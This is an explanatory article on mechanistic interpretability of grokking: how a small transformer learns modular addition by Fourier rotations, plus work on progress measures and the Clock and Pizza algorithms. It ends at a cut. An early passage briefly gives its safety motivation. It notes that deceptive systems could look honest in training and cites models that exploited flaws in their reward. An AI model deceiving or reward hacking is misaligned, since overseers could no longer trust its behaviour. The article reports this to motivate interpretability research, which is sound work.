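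He then expanded the work with Lawrence Chan, Tom Lieberum, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) released *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* in January 2023 and presented it at ICLR that year. Lieberum had built the simplified network early in the project and noticed that the numbers inside it rose and fell in regular waves. Nanda found the algorithm that produced these waves, and Chan checked whether other networks had learned the same algorithm.

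### Why Nanda studied this network

The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to recover a human-readable procedure from a network's weights. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) compared this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which is machine code that people can barely read.

A network that does modular addition is a good subject for reverse-engineering because it is tiny and researchers can test it on every possible input. Other researchers already wanted an explanation of grokking. Nanda admitted that he started because he became absorbed in the puzzle on a holiday, and that he worked out its relevance to AI safety afterwards.

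Nanda mainly hoped to show that researchers could reverse-engineer a trained network. If they could read its algorithm, they would not have to judge it by its outputs alone. Grokking is a small example of why that matters, since a network that memorizes the training examples can get the same perfect training score as one that learns to add. Nanda worried about a similar case in powerful AI systems, where a deceptive system could give the same answers in training as an honest one.

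He was also interested in abilities that appear suddenly. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which making a model as little as 30% larger led it to exploit flaws in its reward. If harmful abilities can appear that abruptly, regular testing may give little warning, so the researchers looked for quantities inside the network that change gradually before a new ability appears. Nanda did not expect grokking itself to matter much for large language models, because they rarely see the same text twice.

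When the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed Nanda about the paper, he was about to join the DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models. He has since become less hopeful about complete reverse-engineering. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had turned from that goal to methods it can test on today's models and connect to concrete safety goals. The small network is still one of the few for which researchers have described nearly the whole calculation.

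### One layer and 113 numbers

Nanda and colleagues used one transformer layer instead of the OpenAI team's two, but kept the width of 128 and the four attention heads. After the heads comes a block of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero if it is negative, a rule called ReLU.

The last step turns the neurons' outputs into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network then converts the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the scores. An answer that scores 15 points higher than another gets about three million times the probability.

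The network reads three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It needs no symbol for the operation because it only adds. The researchers left out layer normalization, a rescaling step in most transformers that would have made the calculation harder to follow.

The addition table modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 equations. The researchers trained on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. Each optimization step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. Training lasted 40,000 steps, with the same optimizer, learning rate and weight decay as in most of the OpenAI team's runs.

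The network had memorized its training equations after about 1,400 steps, and its accuracy on unseen equations climbed to nearly 100% after around 10,000. Its final loss on unseen equations was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99998% for the right answer.

Whether networks generalized after a delay depended on the size of the table. With a modulus of 53, networks never generalized at the original weight decay of 1, but they did when the researchers raised it to 5. With a modulus of 401, networks trained on 30% of the table generalized immediately. The researchers think that weights too small for weight decay to remove can memorize the small table, while 30% of the large one contains so many equations (about 48,000) that learning the rule is easier from the start than memorizing them.

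### Adding by turning

Nanda and colleagues call the network's method the Fourier multiplication algorithm, and later researchers often call it the Clock. It represents each number as a rotation around a circle.

On an ordinary dial with 113 marks, the number n sits at mark n. On a dial with frequency k, it sits k × n marks from the top, going around as many times as necessary. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same mark, so 130 and 17 land in the same place and the network never has to subtract 113.

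The network represents each position on a dial by two numbers, the cosine and the sine of the angle. For frequency k, the number n has the angle wₖn, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The calculation then has four steps, which the network carries out for several frequencies in parallel:

1. The embedding, the part of the network that turns each symbol into a list of numbers, converts a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), and does the same for b.
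2. The attention heads and the neurons multiply these waves together, giving products such as cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb).
3. Two standard trigonometric identities combine the products into the position of the sum:

   cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

   sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

4. For every possible answer c, the output layer measures how closely the position of c matches the position of the sum, and adds the results for all the frequencies:

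   cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b))sin(wₖc)

The cosine in the last step reaches its maximum of 1 only when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

Step 2 is the hard one for a network because both of the numbers being multiplied depend on the question. The other steps only multiply waves by fixed numbers and add them up, which is what layers of weights do. The cosine and sine of c in step 4 are fixed numbers too, since the output layer has a separate row of weights for each possible answer.

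### 50 + 80 on five dials

The network that the researchers studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it has to add 50 and 80 modulo 113, the right answer is 17, because the sum is 130 and 130 − 113 = 17.

On the dial with frequency 14, the number 50 is at mark 22, because 14 × 50 = 700, which is six full turns plus 22. The number 80 is at mark 103. The two turns add up to 125 marks, which is one full turn plus 12. The number 17 is also at mark 12, since 14 × 17 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12. The sum and the answer point in the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. The same is true on the other four dials, so with equal weights 17 gets a total score of 5.

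The number 18 sits at mark 26 on this dial, 14 marks further on, and the cosine is only 0.712. On the other dials 18 does worse:

| Frequency | c = 17 (right) | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

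The column for 25 shows why one frequency is not enough. On the dial with frequency 14, the numbers 17 and 25 are neighbors because a step of 8 moves 112 marks, one short of a full turn. Their scores on that dial are 1 and 0.998, so it barely separates them. Frequency 35 places 25 nearly opposite 17, which rules out 25.

Two frequencies alone do not rule out 33, which is 16 places from the right answer and scores well on both. Frequency 52 counts against it, with a value that works out at −0.65 (the paper gives −0.56). With all five frequencies, 33 is still tied with 1 as the strongest wrong answer, scoring 2.59 against 5 for the right answer.

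Any single frequency has the same weakness, because the right answer always has neighbors on the dial that score only about 0.0015 lower. For a loss as low as this network's, the right answer has to be about 16 points ahead of the closest wrong answers. The network would have to multiply the scores by about 10,000 to get that lead with one frequency, but only by about 7 with five. Weight decay favors using five because the weights can be smaller.

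The table gives each frequency equal weight, but the real network weights frequencies 42 and 52 roughly one and a half times as heavily as the other three.

The circle that the OpenAI team found in its network for addition modulo 97 was probably one of that network's dials. A line joining each number to the one 8 higher went around the circle. On a dial with 97 marks and frequency 12, a step of 8 moves 96 marks, one short of a full turn, so numbers that differ by 8 are neighbors.

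### Waves in the weights

Nanda found the waves with the Fourier transform, a method for rewriting any list of values as a sum of waves. A list of 113 values, one for each number, becomes a constant plus a sine and a cosine at each of 56 frequencies. (Higher frequencies give the same waves again, apart from sign.) A list with no regular pattern usually needs all the frequencies, but a few are enough for one that rises and falls regularly.

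The network's embedding had substantial weight at only six of the 56 frequencies. The later parts of the network used five of them, which the researchers named the key frequencies. They found periodic patterns in every part of the network they examined. For example, as the inputs a and b changed, one head's attention to a repeated with frequency 35, and one neuron's output repeated with frequency 42.

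The network's output scores were simpler still. As functions of a and b, they could contain 12,769 combinations of waves, but only 20 had significant size. These were the products that step 2 requires, four for each of the five key frequencies.

A pattern this sparse is unlikely to arise by chance, but it doesn't by itself show what the network does with the waves. A sparse pattern can also look messy if the researcher analyzes the network with the wrong kind of wave. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which treats modular addition as fully reverse-engineered, examines a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. Such a network appears to use nearly every frequency when analyzed with the waves that suit addition, and earlier work had concluded that its algorithm was different and harder to interpret. The waves become sparse again if the numbers are first put in the order of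 the powers of a suitable number, which turns multiplication into addition.

### Reading the sum from the neurons

The next evidence comes from the weights that turn the neurons' outputs into scores. The attention output can also reach the scores by a route that bypasses the neurons, but accuracy did not change when the researchers cut that route. They could therefore treat the last stage as a single table of weights, with a row for each of the 113 answers and a column for each of the 512 neurons.

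If the algorithm is right, each column of the table should be a mixture of ten waves, cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) at each of the five key frequencies. Mixtures of those waves reproduced the table with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall size, the closest match between the trained network and the algorithm.

Each of the ten waves also corresponds to one particular weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. For the wave cos(w₁₄c), for example, that sum should be a multiple of cos(w₁₄(a+b)). The researchers calculated it for every pair of inputs and found that its two largest parts were

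44.6 cos(w₁₄a)cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a)sin(w₁₄b)

The trigonometric identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they nearly are. A single multiple of cos(w₁₄(a+b)) accounts for 93.2% of the variation in this sum. For the other nine waves, the figure is between 93.5% and 98.2%.

The researchers then checked the whole calculation. They compared the network's scores for every pair of inputs and every possible answer, about 1.4 million in all, with a weighted sum of the five cosines from step 4. Although only its five weights could be adjusted, this sum accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

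Part of this match follows from the network giving the right answers. Any scores that depend only on how far c is from the correct sum can be written as waves in a+b−c, using up to 56 frequencies. The fit also shows that five frequencies are enough, but evidence that the network computes the scores with trigonometry has to come from inside the network.

### How the network multiplies

The researchers traced the multiplication through the attention heads and the neurons, and here the match with the algorithm is loosest.

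An attention head at the equals sign divides its attention between a and b, with almost none left for the equals sign. If p is the share that goes to a, then b gets about 1 − p. For each head, the researchers found that p was close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. This formula accounted for 97.9% to 99.1% of the variation in p, depending on the head.

A simplified case shows how such a head multiplies. Suppose that p = 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), where α is a fixed number, and that the head copies cos(wa) from one position and cos(wb) from the other. Its output is then

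p cos(wa) + (1 − p) cos(wb) = 0.5(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

Multiplying out the square gives −2α cos(wa)cos(wb), one of the products the algorithm needs. It also gives the squares of the two cosines, which the rest of the network has to cancel.

Two of the four heads work roughly like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two both follow frequency 42 with almost exactly opposite patterns, so when one attends more to a, the other attends more to b. Since both copy the same information, the variation in attention cancels, and the pair passes on the waves for a and b at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding's weights small, so the network uses two heads to amplify them.

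By this account, the heads make products at only two of the five frequencies, so the neurons must make them at 14, 41 and 42. A neuron only adds its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero, but several together can roughly approximate multiplication. For any numbers x and y, |x + y| − |x − y| has the same sign as xy and twice the size of whichever number is closer to zero. Four ReLU neurons can calculate it, since |x| is the ReLU of x plus the ReLU of −x. This shows that setting negative totals to zero is enough to make a network respond to x and y jointly, but the evidence doesn't show that the trained neurons use this arrangement.

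The researchers fitted each neuron's output with a formula containing only the waves for a and b at one key frequency and the products of those waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the formula accounted for more than 85% of the variation. The neurons fell into groups by frequency. The 44 neurons that followed frequency 14, for instance, affected the scores almost entirely through waves of frequency 14. The network therefore runs several copies of the calculation side by side, one for each frequency, and combines them only at the end.

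It is less certain how much of the multiplication happens in the attention heads and how much in the neurons. While making its video, Welch Labs repeated the analysis and found more evidence of products in the attention heads than in the ReLU neurons.

With perfect sines, cosines and products, the algorithm would always give the right answer the highest score. The embedding can hold perfect sines and cosines because it has a separate list for each number, which can contain any values. The trained network only approximates the algorithm, most closely in the output weights and least closely in the products. Seventy-nine neurons, about 15%, did not fit the single-frequency formula well.

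### Removing and replacing parts

A formula can fit a network's internal numbers without describing what produces its answers. To test their formulas, the researchers substituted them for parts of the trained network, or removed parts altogether (called ablation), and measured the loss again. Assigning equal probability to each of the 113 possible answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| What the researchers changed | Loss afterwards |
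|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replaced the 433 well-fitted neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cut the neurons down to the parts of the formulas for cos(wₖ(a+b)) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replaced the scores with the weighted sum of five cosines | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Removed every wave from the scores except those at the key frequencies | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Kept only the ten weighted sums of neurons that match the output waves | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
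| Removed those ten sums and kept everything else | 5.27 |

The strongest result is in the last row. With only the ten sums that the algorithm uses removed, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

The drops in loss barely change the network's predictions, because it already gave every right answer almost all the probability. A fall from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ changes that probability only in the seventh decimal place. But the drops do show that whatever the formulas leave out was not helping. If the network had relied on a second method for some of the equations, removing everything outside the key frequencies would have made its answers to those equations worse.

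The tests are less informative about how the network makes the products. When the researchers replaced the 433 neurons, they left the other 79 unchanged. Removing waves from the scores only tests the end of the calculation. Cutting the neurons down to the two terms in a+b tests an earlier step, and the loss fell, which is good evidence that those terms carry the answer. But this test starts from the neurons' outputs, after the network has done the multiplying.

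Setting the output of all four attention heads to zero raised the loss to 24.3, so the network needs them. The formula for how the heads divide their attention leaves out a slight curve in the real network's response. To test whether the curve mattered, the researchers replaced it with a straight line, and the loss fell slightly, to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of removal to build two measures, restricted loss and excluded loss, that track the algorithm's growth during training.

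### Other networks, other frequencies

All of these numbers come from one trained network, so the researchers trained four more with the same settings and different random seeds. They found the same algorithm in each, but the frequencies were different every time. One network used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 17, 32, 42 and 51.

This is what one would expect if nothing favors one frequency over another. Because 113 is prime, relabeling the numbers on the dial for one frequency turns it into the dial for any other, and the network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols. The random starting weights probably determine which frequencies it ends up with.

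In the four extra networks, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss from just over 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.6 × 10⁻⁷. The weighted sums of the neurons matched the waves in a+b about as well as in the main network.

The researchers repeated the analysis on networks with different amounts of training data, two layers instead of one, or a different modulus. In some networks, they also replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The last column gives the share of variation in each network's scores accounted for by cosines at its key frequencies.

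| Networks | Number trained | Key frequencies in each | Variation in scores accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% or 90% of the table | 5 | 3 to 5 | 91–99% |
| 80% of the table | 1 | 2 | 64% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84–92% |
| Modulus 53 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 89–98% |
| Modulus 109 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 95–98% |
| Dropout of 50% of neurons | 3 | 5 to 7 | 86–89% |
| Dropout of 20% of neurons | 3 | 8 or 9 | 71–74% |

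Nanda and colleagues conclude that all the networks they trained with weight decay that generalized use some version of the algorithm. Most of the table supports this conclusion, but the network trained on 80% of the equations is an exception. It answered more than 99.95% of the unseen equations correctly, yet its two key frequencies leave more than a third of the variation in its scores unexplained. It may use another frequency that the method for picking key frequencies missed, or it may do something else as well.

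The networks trained with 20% dropout also fit poorly. They were less accurate, at about 99.6%, and their embeddings were not sparse. The researchers suggest that these networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its calculation because any neuron may be missing at a given step.

All of these networks are small transformers trained in similar ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained in other settings can add in different ways.

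Networks trained on at least 60% of the addition table generalized immediately. Nearly all of them used the same algorithm as the networks that grokked, so the algorithm alone cannot explain the delay in generalization.

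## How progress measures track change before the test score moves

At step 5,000 of Nanda and colleagues' main run, the network had a perfect training score but poor accuracy on unseen equations. The networks they trained on only 10% or 20% of the addition table also memorized their equations and did badly on the rest. The main network generalized about 5,000 steps later, while the others had not generalized after 40,000 steps. Validation accuracy at step 5,000 could not have shown which network would generalize with more training.

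To tell such runs apart, researchers look for a progress measure. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) use the term for a number, computed from the state of a run, such as its current weights, that predicts how long the network will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues also want the measure to be causally linked to the jump in test score.

### Restricted and excluded loss

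Nanda and colleagues built their measures from the algorithm they had found and its five key frequencies. They had saved copies of the network throughout training, and they checked the earlier copies to see how much of the algorithm was already there.

Restricted loss is the loss the network would have if it could use only the algorithm. To compute it, the researchers write the network's scores for every pair of inputs as a sum of waves in a and b. They keep the constant term and the waves that make up cos(wₖ(a+b)) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) at the five key frequencies, set all the other waves to zero, and calculate the loss from the result.

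Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training equations with only the five key frequencies removed. Memorization should draw on all 56 frequencies, so the loss should stay low if the network has memorized the answers and be high if it calculates them with the algorithm.

The researchers also tracked how few frequencies the weights use, measuring this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if all the frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all the strength. Their last measure is the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay pushes down.

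### Three phases

These measures divide the main run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| | Memorization (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (steps 1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (steps 9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Stays low | Stays low |
| Loss on unseen equations | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
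| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

At step 1,400 the network could answer its training equations without the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 steps it came to depend on them more and more. Its training answers stayed correct throughout, so neither of the usual accuracy curves showed that its method was changing.

The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues take this as a sign that weight decay drives both phases. They also trained a network without weight decay, and it did not generalize. Its excluded loss never rose, which suggests the algorithm never started to form. For these two networks at least, excluded loss differed thousands of steps before the test scores did.

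### Why the score moves last

During circuit formation, the network contains both a growing algorithm and the remains of its memorized answers, and the final scores are the sum of the two. On a training equation, both parts favor the right answer. On an unseen equation, the memorizing part still adds to the scores of all 113 answers without helping to identify the right one.

Suppose the algorithm already scores the right answer 5 points above every other answer, and the memorizing part of the network adds random noise to each score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, one of the 112 wrong answers will usually score higher than the right one, and the network will be right only about 8% of the time. If the standard deviation shrinks to 1 point, the network will be right about 99% of the time, although the algorithm has not improved.

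The researchers found direct evidence for this account. Accuracy rose when they kept only the five key frequencies in partly trained versions of the network. The algorithm could already answer unseen equations before the network had removed the noise. Restricted loss removes the noise by calculation, so it falls earlier than the ordinary loss.

### How gradual the change is

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from gradual change and only looks sudden. The evidence is strongest for circuit formation. Excluded loss and the strength of the cosine waves in the network's scores both rose over thousands of steps.

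An average can hide several sudden changes. When the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition, with new problems at every step, the loss curve had small bumps where the network learned individual digits of the answer. For the main network, they also plotted the five frequencies separately, which provides a check on the average. Each one grew without a jump, though the curves bend where one phase ends and the next begins.

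Cleanup is less gradual. Restricted loss bends when generalization begins, and the Gini coefficient and the sum of squared weights both change sharply at that point. Even so, cleanup lasted 4,600 steps, more than three times as long as memorization.

### The same phases in other networks

Four more networks with different random seeds went through the same phases. All five finished memorizing at around step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. In these runs, the length of the memorization phase therefore did not predict how long the test score would take to improve.

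The researchers saw the same behavior with a modulus of 109 as with 113. In a two-layer transformer, excluded loss also changed fairly smoothly before the network generalized, but sudden disturbances, which the researchers link to the optimizer, made these runs harder to interpret. They showed excluded loss for only one of the two-layer networks. Networks that generalized immediately, such as those with a modulus of 401, had no flat stretch in the test score during which a measure could reveal progress early.

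Not every network that generalized had a high Gini coefficient. Its final value for the embedding was between 0.55 and 0.80 in networks trained with weight decay, but only 0.19 to 0.26 in networks trained with dropout, which also answered nearly all unseen equations correctly. A researcher who waited for the embedding to become sparse would have wrongly concluded that the dropout networks had not learned the rule.

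### The problem of hindsight

The key frequencies differ from one network to the next, and the researchers read them off the weights after training. They could not have calculated restricted loss at step 5,000 of an unfinished run, because they did not yet know which frequencies to keep. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on reading algorithms from networks, researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first, then apply the measure to earlier versions of the network.

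Choosing the frequencies after training could also make the learning process look tidier than it was. If a frequency grew for a while and then died out, restricted loss would exclude it as noise.

In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues avoid having to choose key frequencies by computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. They report that the curves look much the same. A researcher could use this version during a run, but only on a task whose solution is known to consist of waves.

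Even then, the measure would not predict when the jump will come. The researchers write that they have no general notion of a critical point that would let them do so. They also note that the reverse-engineering took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply to small networks on a single task. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) argues that existing theory does not adequately explain why a well-designed measure captures grokking.

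### Hidden progress in a task with no partial credit

Barak and colleagues had found their measure differently, through a proof about how networks learn. They studied sparse parity. In one version, each input is 50 bits long, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in three secret positions is even or odd. The network has to find those positions among 19,600 possible combinations. Knowing two of them predicts the label no better than knowing none, so accuracy doesn't show when the network is getting closer.

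Networks of many kinds learned the task, usually performing at chance for a long time and then improving suddenly. In the main experiments, the researchers used new examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed set to memorize, and the training error also stayed flat until the improvement. When the researchers limited the number of examples and added weight decay, the networks grokked.

One explanation of the flat stretch is that training wanders at random until it hits on the answer. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject this:

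- A random search sometimes gets lucky early. In a million trials, no network finished in far fewer steps than the median.
- Networks that started from the same weights took about the same time, even when they saw different examples. Under a random search the time should depend on luck during training.
- A wider network would search more combinations at once and finish proportionally sooner. In the experiments, extra width stopped helping beyond a certain size.

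They also proved that the signal is there from the start in some simplified cases. For a single neuron whose weights all begin at 1, the average first update already treats the secret positions slightly differently from the others. The gap is on the order of 1/50 for 50 bits and three secret positions, but training can add to it with each step. For another simplified network, they proved that the share of training time that passes before the error falls below 49% approaches 100% as the number of bits grows.

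Their measure, which follows from the proof, is the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose steadily while the error was flat. They also computed it for a network trained on random labels, where there was nothing to learn, and it behaved differently. This comparison tests for false alarms, and many later proposals lack such a test.

Barak and colleagues could calculate this without a finished network, but they needed a theory of how networks learn parity. Weight movement may not mean the same thing on another task.

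### Where these measures gave almost no warning

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tried both kinds of measure on a different parity task. Their network has to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both even or both odd. The full table of answers is a checkerboard, so the researchers knew the exact solution and could build a version of restricted loss that keeps only the checkerboard pattern in the network's output.

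In the four runs examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole flat stretch and began to fall only about 50 steps before the ordinary loss on unseen pairs did. Weight movement leveled off early in training. The strength of the checkerboard pattern in the network's last hidden layer stayed near zero until the network generalized. Total weight size was not a useful early sign either, since it stayed within about 4% of its value at the end of memorization across 30 runs.

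Knowing the solution is therefore not enough to get an early warning. Either these networks learn the rule late, or they make earlier progress in a form that the measures miss. Lin and Wang have evidence for the second.

At regular points in the flat stretch, they copied the network, raised or lowered weight decay by 1% to 5% for 500 steps, then restored the original setting and recorded when each copy generalized. In one run the network finished memorizing at step 375 and generalized at around step 9,600. Changes made before about step 5,000 had erratic effects. After that, larger increases made generalization come earlier and larger decreases delayed it more, though accuracy on unseen pairs was still at chance. They estimated that this pattern appeared roughly 4,000 steps before accuracy reached 90%.

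The researchers found a similar pattern on sparse parity and on addition modulo 67. In a fourth setting, which used a different penalty on large weights, the full ordering appeared only near the point of generalization.

This is good evidence that something changes inside the network long before its test score does, but the method cannot give advance warning of generalization. The researchers had to train every copy until it generalized to learn whether a change at step 5,000 had an orderly effect. The example run alone needed 3,310 copies.

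The runs were also far from typical. Of 1,000 networks trained on the checkerboard task, 177 reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs and 105 had the long, clean plateau that the method needs. For sparse parity, 24 of 508 qualified. Only modular addition needed no selection, and all 16 of its networks showed the pattern. The researchers studied only networks that generalized, so it is unknown whether the same order would appear in a network that never does.

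### Signals that need no known solution

Other researchers have looked for signals that can be measured without knowing the rule the network is learning. Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, use only the learning curve from the first few epochs. They found that certain slow oscillations in this curve are a sign that the network will grok if trained much longer, and they detect them with a Fourier transform. The method is meant to help researchers choose settings without running every combination to the end. It predicts whether a network will grok, but not at which step.

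*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) measures how the network's parts share information as a group. Information is redundant if several parts each carry it, and synergistic if it appears only when several parts are considered together. The paper criticizes earlier measures as mostly heuristic, including those based on weight size and on the gap that Barak and colleagues used.

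Researchers have since proposed many more progress measures. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), which audits whether such metrics measure what they should, cites work on spectral entropy, topological signatures and detecting a late collapse in which a network loses its ability to generalize.

One of the proposals with the most detailed results is the commutator defect. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures whether the order of two training steps matters. He takes two random batches of training examples, A and B, and updates the network on A and then on B. From the same starting weights, he also updates it on B and then on A. The defect is the distance between the two results, scaled by the size of the steps:

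D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of weights, η is the learning rate used for the test, and g_A and g_B are the gradients, which give the direction and size of each update. If the loss is close to linear around the current weights, the order of the steps makes almost no difference and D is near zero. A large D means the first step changes the second, which happens when the loss surface curves strongly. Calculating D takes only the training data and a few extra steps.

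Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training. In his earlier work on arithmetic modulo 97, it went off 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalized. In the 2026 paper, he tested the alarm on two language-like tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, a network trained on only 50 examples tracks how deeply a series of parentheses is nested.

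On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm went off before the model generalized in 11 of them and never went off in the other, which generalized at step 2,500. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked. The table of results lists an early alarm for all 15, although Xu elsewhere counts 14. In one of these runs, the alarm went off at step 1,000, only 200 steps before the model generalized.

The warnings were often very early, by up to 112,000 steps on SCAN, but they were poor guides to timing. Runs with the same settings and different random seeds could set off the alarm at the same step and then wait for very different lengths of time:

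| Task and learning rate | Alarm at step | Network generalized at step |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |

On SCAN, Xu fits the warning time with the formula 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the step at which the network generalizes. The formula accounts for 99% of the variation, but much of that is automatic because the alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while generalization came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. In the slow runs, the warning time was therefore nearly equal to T. The formula also fails for long runs. For the slowest one, it gives a warning time of about 140,000 steps, which is longer than the run itself.

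Xu tested for a causal link by removing the part of each update that lay outside the few directions in which the weights had mostly been moving. This delayed or prevented grokking on all three kinds of task, but removing part of every update might slow any kind of learning, which weakens the evidence. Xu also disturbed training in ways meant to increase the defect. This sped up grokking on Dyck, had mixed effects on SCAN and had no effect on modular arithmetic. Xu reports a best speed-up on SCAN of about 32% relative to the fastest normal run, but his step counts, 8,500 against 9,500, give about 11%.

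He also tried an alternative signal, the share of the weights' movement that lies along a single direction. On Dyck, this share began to fall before the network generalized, as it had in modular arithmetic. On SCAN, it kept rising through generalization and beyond, so a researcher waiting for it to fall would have missed the generalization.

False alarms are the least tested part of Xu's method. His per-run tables list only runs that grokked, but he reports that curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in modular-arithmetic networks that never did. The alarm requires only a tenfold rise, so some of those networks could have set it off if their defect also passed 20. Xu distinguishes networks that grok from those that don't by checking whether the defect lines up with the directions in which the network has been learning. On Dyck, this alignment was two to three times the chance level shortly before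 grokking, and it stayed near chance in networks trained without weight decay.

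## Later tests of the modular-addition explanation

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues claim to "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". Other researchers soon tested the claim on different networks and tasks.

### A second way to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed so that every position always got the same weight. The heads in the second network could therefore add information from the two inputs but could not multiply it. Both networks learned to add perfectly, and both arranged the numbers in circles.

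The network with ordinary attention used the Clock, the algorithm Nanda had found. The other network averaged the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees, so their midpoint lies inside the circle at 210 degrees. Their sum is 2. The pair 0 and 2 has the same sum, and its midpoint lies at 30 degrees, directly across the center. All pairs that sum to 2 have their midpoints on one line through the center, and every other sum has its own line. The network finds the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on. The areas closest to each line look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza.

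The midpoint points in the direction of half the sum, so the network has to double its angle to get the answer. It can do this approximately with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within about 0.17 of cos 2t. The researchers traced this step through the weights of another network without attention. For one of its circles, 44 neurons together closely matched the doubled-angle wave.

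At a single frequency, the Pizza gives answer c the score

|cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)| · cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

The Clock's score is the second factor alone. The Pizza's extra factor makes it unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On the 12-hour dial, 10 and 4 are exactly opposite, as are 7 and 1, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center. The network cannot use that midpoint to distinguish 10 + 4 = 2 from 7 + 1 = 8.

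With an odd modulus, no two numbers sit exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some come close, so the network combines several circles. The main Pizza network used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the extra factor is only 0.03 at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, but it is 0.93 at frequency 17, so that circle can still supply the answer. When the researchers kept only one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got them all right.

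### Telling the two apart

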